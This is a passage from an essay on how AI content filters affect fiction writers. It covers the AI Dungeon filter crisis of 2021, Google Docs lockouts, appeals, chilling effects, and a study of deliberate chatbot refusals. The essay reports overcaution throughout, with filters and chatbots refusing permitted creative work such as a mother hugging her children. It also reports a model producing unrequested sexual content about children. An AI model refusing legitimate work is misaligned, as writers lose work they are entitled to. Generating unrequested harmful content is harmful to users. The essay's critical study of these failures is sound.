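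All the models Yi and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well newer ones play villains. More recent evidence about softened fiction comes from users. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. The company has restricted what its characters may say, presumably because so many of its users were minors, and some users complained that the characters had become less exciting and creative. Complaints about too little sexual content far outnumbered complaints about too much, but a smaller group described characters who pushed them into sexual scenes they hadn't asked for, including coercive ones, and restrictions that frustrate other users may protect this group.

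### AI Dungeon in 2021

The best-documented case of a filter going wrong involves AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which a language model continues whatever the player types. Its maker, a small company called Latitude, relied on OpenAI's models. In early 2021, OpenAI found through monitoring that some players were using the game to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*.

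In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it agreed with the ban but had very little time. It could build its own filter quickly or use OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. It built its own and, according to Utah Business, began testing it on 26 April without telling players.

The filter blocked many innocent stories. TechSpot reported that a player couldn't turn on an "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, a player describes a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle that the filter flagged just after a swear word. In another of the player's stories, the game wouldn't let a mother hug her children goodbye before work. The filter also missed some stories that it should have flagged.

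A rule against sexual stories about children applies whatever a story's stance toward its subject, so it should be among the easier rules to apply. A human reviewer would have known at once that the laptop was not a child. Ignoring stance did not prevent these mistakes, because Latitude's filter relied on crude clues such as certain words and phrases.

Besides having sentences blocked, players could have their private stories read by Latitude's staff if the filter flagged them. If a flag seemed correct, staff might look through the player's other stories too. One player told Vice that they had used the game to work through their own experience of childhood sexual abuse, and a flag could expose such personal writing to a stranger.

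Latitude also banned some players by mistake, including some who hadn't written the offending text. Players later found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to train its version of the model, and Latitude then found more in OpenAI's underlying model. The game could therefore produce sexual content about children without any prompting, and the player whose story contained it could lose their account. Latitude has since apologised.

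In August 2021, Latitude stopped having staff read private stories. It also arranged with OpenAI to send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to one of Latitude's own models. Players could continue their stories, but more slowly.

Latitude has since separated blocking from punishment. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, players face no flags or bans for anything in a private, single-player story, but the model still may not generate material that "promotes or glorifies" the sexual exploitation of children. The game produces several possible replies each time, and if the filter rejects one, the player usually gets another, so a false positive does the player almost no harm. However, people who deliberately seek prohibited material don't risk their accounts either, which leaves the filter as the only safeguard.

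### Locked manuscripts

A writer can also lose her files without using AI. At the end of March 2024, the romance writer K. Renee lost access to Google Docs, where she kept ten unfinished works totalling more than 200,000 words. She had been sharing the drafts with early readers. Drawing on Madeline Ashby's reporting in Wired, the novelist Cory Doctorow writes in *Unpersoned* (2024) that Google cited "inappropriate" content. Renee never regained access or learned what had triggered the lockout. Doctorow adds that the same thing happened to many other romance writers.

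Google may not have made a mistake under its own rules. Its *Abuse Program Policies & Enforcement* allows the company to review, restrict or remove files and close accounts, and restrictions stay in place unless the owner wins an appeal. According to TechRadar's *Google Drive could soon start locking your files*, Google's rules cover sexually explicit material. But Google's *Learn about exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes* lists photographs of nude Greek statues as likely to qualify for an artistic exception. Renee could hardly argue that a passage also qualified without knowing which one had caused the problem.

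The restriction TechRadar describes is milder than what happened to Renee, because the owner can still open the file and only other people are blocked. The Geekiary's *Google Docs is No Longer Safe for Fandom*, by a fan writer, reports a restriction on explicit fan fiction and suggests that unshared stories may be safe. The writer had kept explicit stories in Google Docs since at least 2011 without problems. These accounts show that such restrictions happen, but not how often.

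Appeals are supposed to correct mistaken refusals. Gao and colleagues read the policies of 14 AI tools in late 2024 and found that only five clearly explained how to appeal without going to court. Most of those appeal processes covered restricted accounts, not refused requests or deleted text. A user whom OpenAI had banned over its image generator waited about five months to get the account back. Another user appealed a decision by the image generator Midjourney and was told that its AI moderator had flagged the request as probably breaking the rules.

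Twelve of the same 14 policies make users liable for what the tool generates. The AI Dungeon bans show how unfair this can be when the model adds something the user never requested, though it is reasonable to hold people responsible for what they publish.

A novelist can avoid the worst of these losses, losing the book itself, by keeping copies on her own computer. A backup won't restore her account or her readers' access to a shared draft.

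### Subjects that writers stop suggesting

A cautious writer may drop an idea before submitting it. Gao and colleagues quote a person who had received so many warnings from ChatGPT's image generator that they would give up on ideas for fear of another, and who eventually stopped using the tool. During the AI Dungeon dispute, a security researcher similarly said that players suddenly had to consider whether each line was appropriate before typing it.

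This evidence is anecdotal, and better evidence would be hard to get. A company's records include the requests it refused but not the ones writers never sent. Researchers could give similar writers tools with either a strict or a loose filter, without telling them which, and compare the subjects the two groups proposed after a month.

AI filters aren't the only influence on which subjects writers avoid. Self-published authors already have reason to avoid some subjects because booksellers and payment companies may remove the finished work. An author who drops a rape scene from her outline may be worried about a bookseller's rules rather than a chatbot's refusal.

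Some ideas deserve to be dropped, and a writer who abandons a plan to describe a real neighbour's murder has probably made a good decision. The writers who lose out are those who would have followed the rules anyway but can't tell where the limits are, so they avoid material the rules allow. Clearer rules would help these writers without permitting anything new.

### Who runs into filters most

Some of the comedians thought that moderation gave minorities more trouble than other people. One had written a comic monologue about Asian women and received a reply about keeping the environment respectful and inclusive. Another pointed out that the chatbot raised concerns about that monologue but readily wrote one from a white man's point of view. A third couldn't use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to find other ways to make the point. This comedian suspected that people of colour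 would run into this problem more often because they have more reason to write about such subjects.

The white man's monologue is a telling comparison, but it is only one, made with a 2023 chatbot. Mirowski and colleagues didn't send matched requests many times to see whether the difference persisted. The moderation services that Proebsting and colleagues tested had raised error rates for text about most groups, including white people and men. The burden of mistaken refusals is probably uneven, though not always in the way the comedians expected.

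Mistaken refusals can also affect some writers more than others even when a filter treats every group alike. If a filter wrongly blocks one in ten stories about sexual abuse and one in a thousand about office life, survivors who write about what happened to them will be mistakenly refused far more often than people who write office comedies. Checking that the filter treats men and women equally wouldn't reveal this, so a company would also have to check its error rates by subject.

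Some unequal treatment has causes other than moderation. A comedian who switched the conversation to Indian languages still got characters called Maria, Evan and Lexi. The participants blamed training data for much of this, and a looser filter would not have changed the names.

### Can a refusal help a writer?

A writer who relies too much on a chatbot might benefit if it sometimes said no. *Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and Zhu, 2026) tested this idea with 22 creative writers. They brought ordinary requests from their own work, such as planning a plot, continuing a story or improving a draft, and the researchers had instructed a chatbot to refuse them all. It explained what an AI couldn't do or why the writer shouldn't ask, and suggested three things to do instead, such as visiting a café to collect details. It refused in several tones, from romantic to insulting.

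Some refusals did make writers think. One had been ready to accept the AI's changes but decided to look for other people's experiences first, to make the story more realistic. Another, writing about a real religion, realised that the AI's feedback might lead to a story readers disliked.

The timing of a refusal mattered a good deal, but the writers disagreed about when one was useful. One said that a refusal at the very beginning, when ideas are least clear, might make people give up. Another found refusals merely annoying once they knew what they wanted to write. Some welcomed a challenge, while others disliked being scolded by a tool.

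These results are weak evidence in favour of mistaken content refusals. The requests were harmless, and the chatbot gave reasons and alternatives when it refused, whereas Gao and colleagues found that real refusals often lacked these. The writers also knew in advance that the chatbot would refuse, and they were taking part in a study rather than trying to meet a deadline. Qin and colleagues recorded what participants thought of the refusals but didn't test whether their writing improved.

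The study does suggest a better way to refuse. If a model won't write an explicit scene, it could say plainly which part it can't write and offer a specific alternative, such as the conversation the next morning. A writer who wants refusals to push her into doing more of the work herself could turn on a setting for them. She would then have chosen the refusals, and could turn them off when she was in a hurry.

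### Moving to a more permissive tool

A writer who is repeatedly refused can switch to another service. Gao and colleagues found almost no moderation on NovelAI, a service for writing stories, and others, such as RedQuill, advertise unfiltered erotic stories. Switching is a good solution for many people, and having that option weakens the claim that one company's refusal amounts to censorship. Similarly, Vintage published *American Psycho* after Simon & Schuster rejected it.

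A writer whose request is refused may have to use a weaker model. Gupta and colleagues note that services for erotica often use smaller, customised models, and AI Dungeon's players got slower replies when Latitude's own models generated them instead. A small model may write an explicit scene but contradict earlier details, such as whether the heroine has a sister. If the writer uses a stronger model for the rest of the novel, she has to move the outline and earlier chapters between two tools and make the styles match.

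A model that portrays villains better need not be much weaker overall. GLM-4.6, which portrayed villains best in the test by Yi and colleagues, scored 1,422 on Arena, compared with 1,451 for the leading Gemini model. That gap means people would prefer Gemini's answer only about 54% of the time.

Permissive tools can also expose people to material they don't want. AI Dungeon's model sometimes produced sexual content about children that users hadn't asked for, and a service with almost no moderation has little to stop that. If a writer publishes a scene through Amazon or Kobo, it still has to satisfy their rules, even if a permissive tool helped write it.

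The largest hidden harm to writers may be a loss of privacy. During the dispute over AI Dungeon's filter, a security researcher revealed flaws that had exposed everything players typed, and estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. Someone who stole that data could have used it for blackmail. A service that attracts people by promising not to judge their fantasies will collect many such stories, so a writer has good reason to find out how it stores them before she signs up. She can avoid the problem by running a model on her own computer, but without expensive hardware she can only run a small one.
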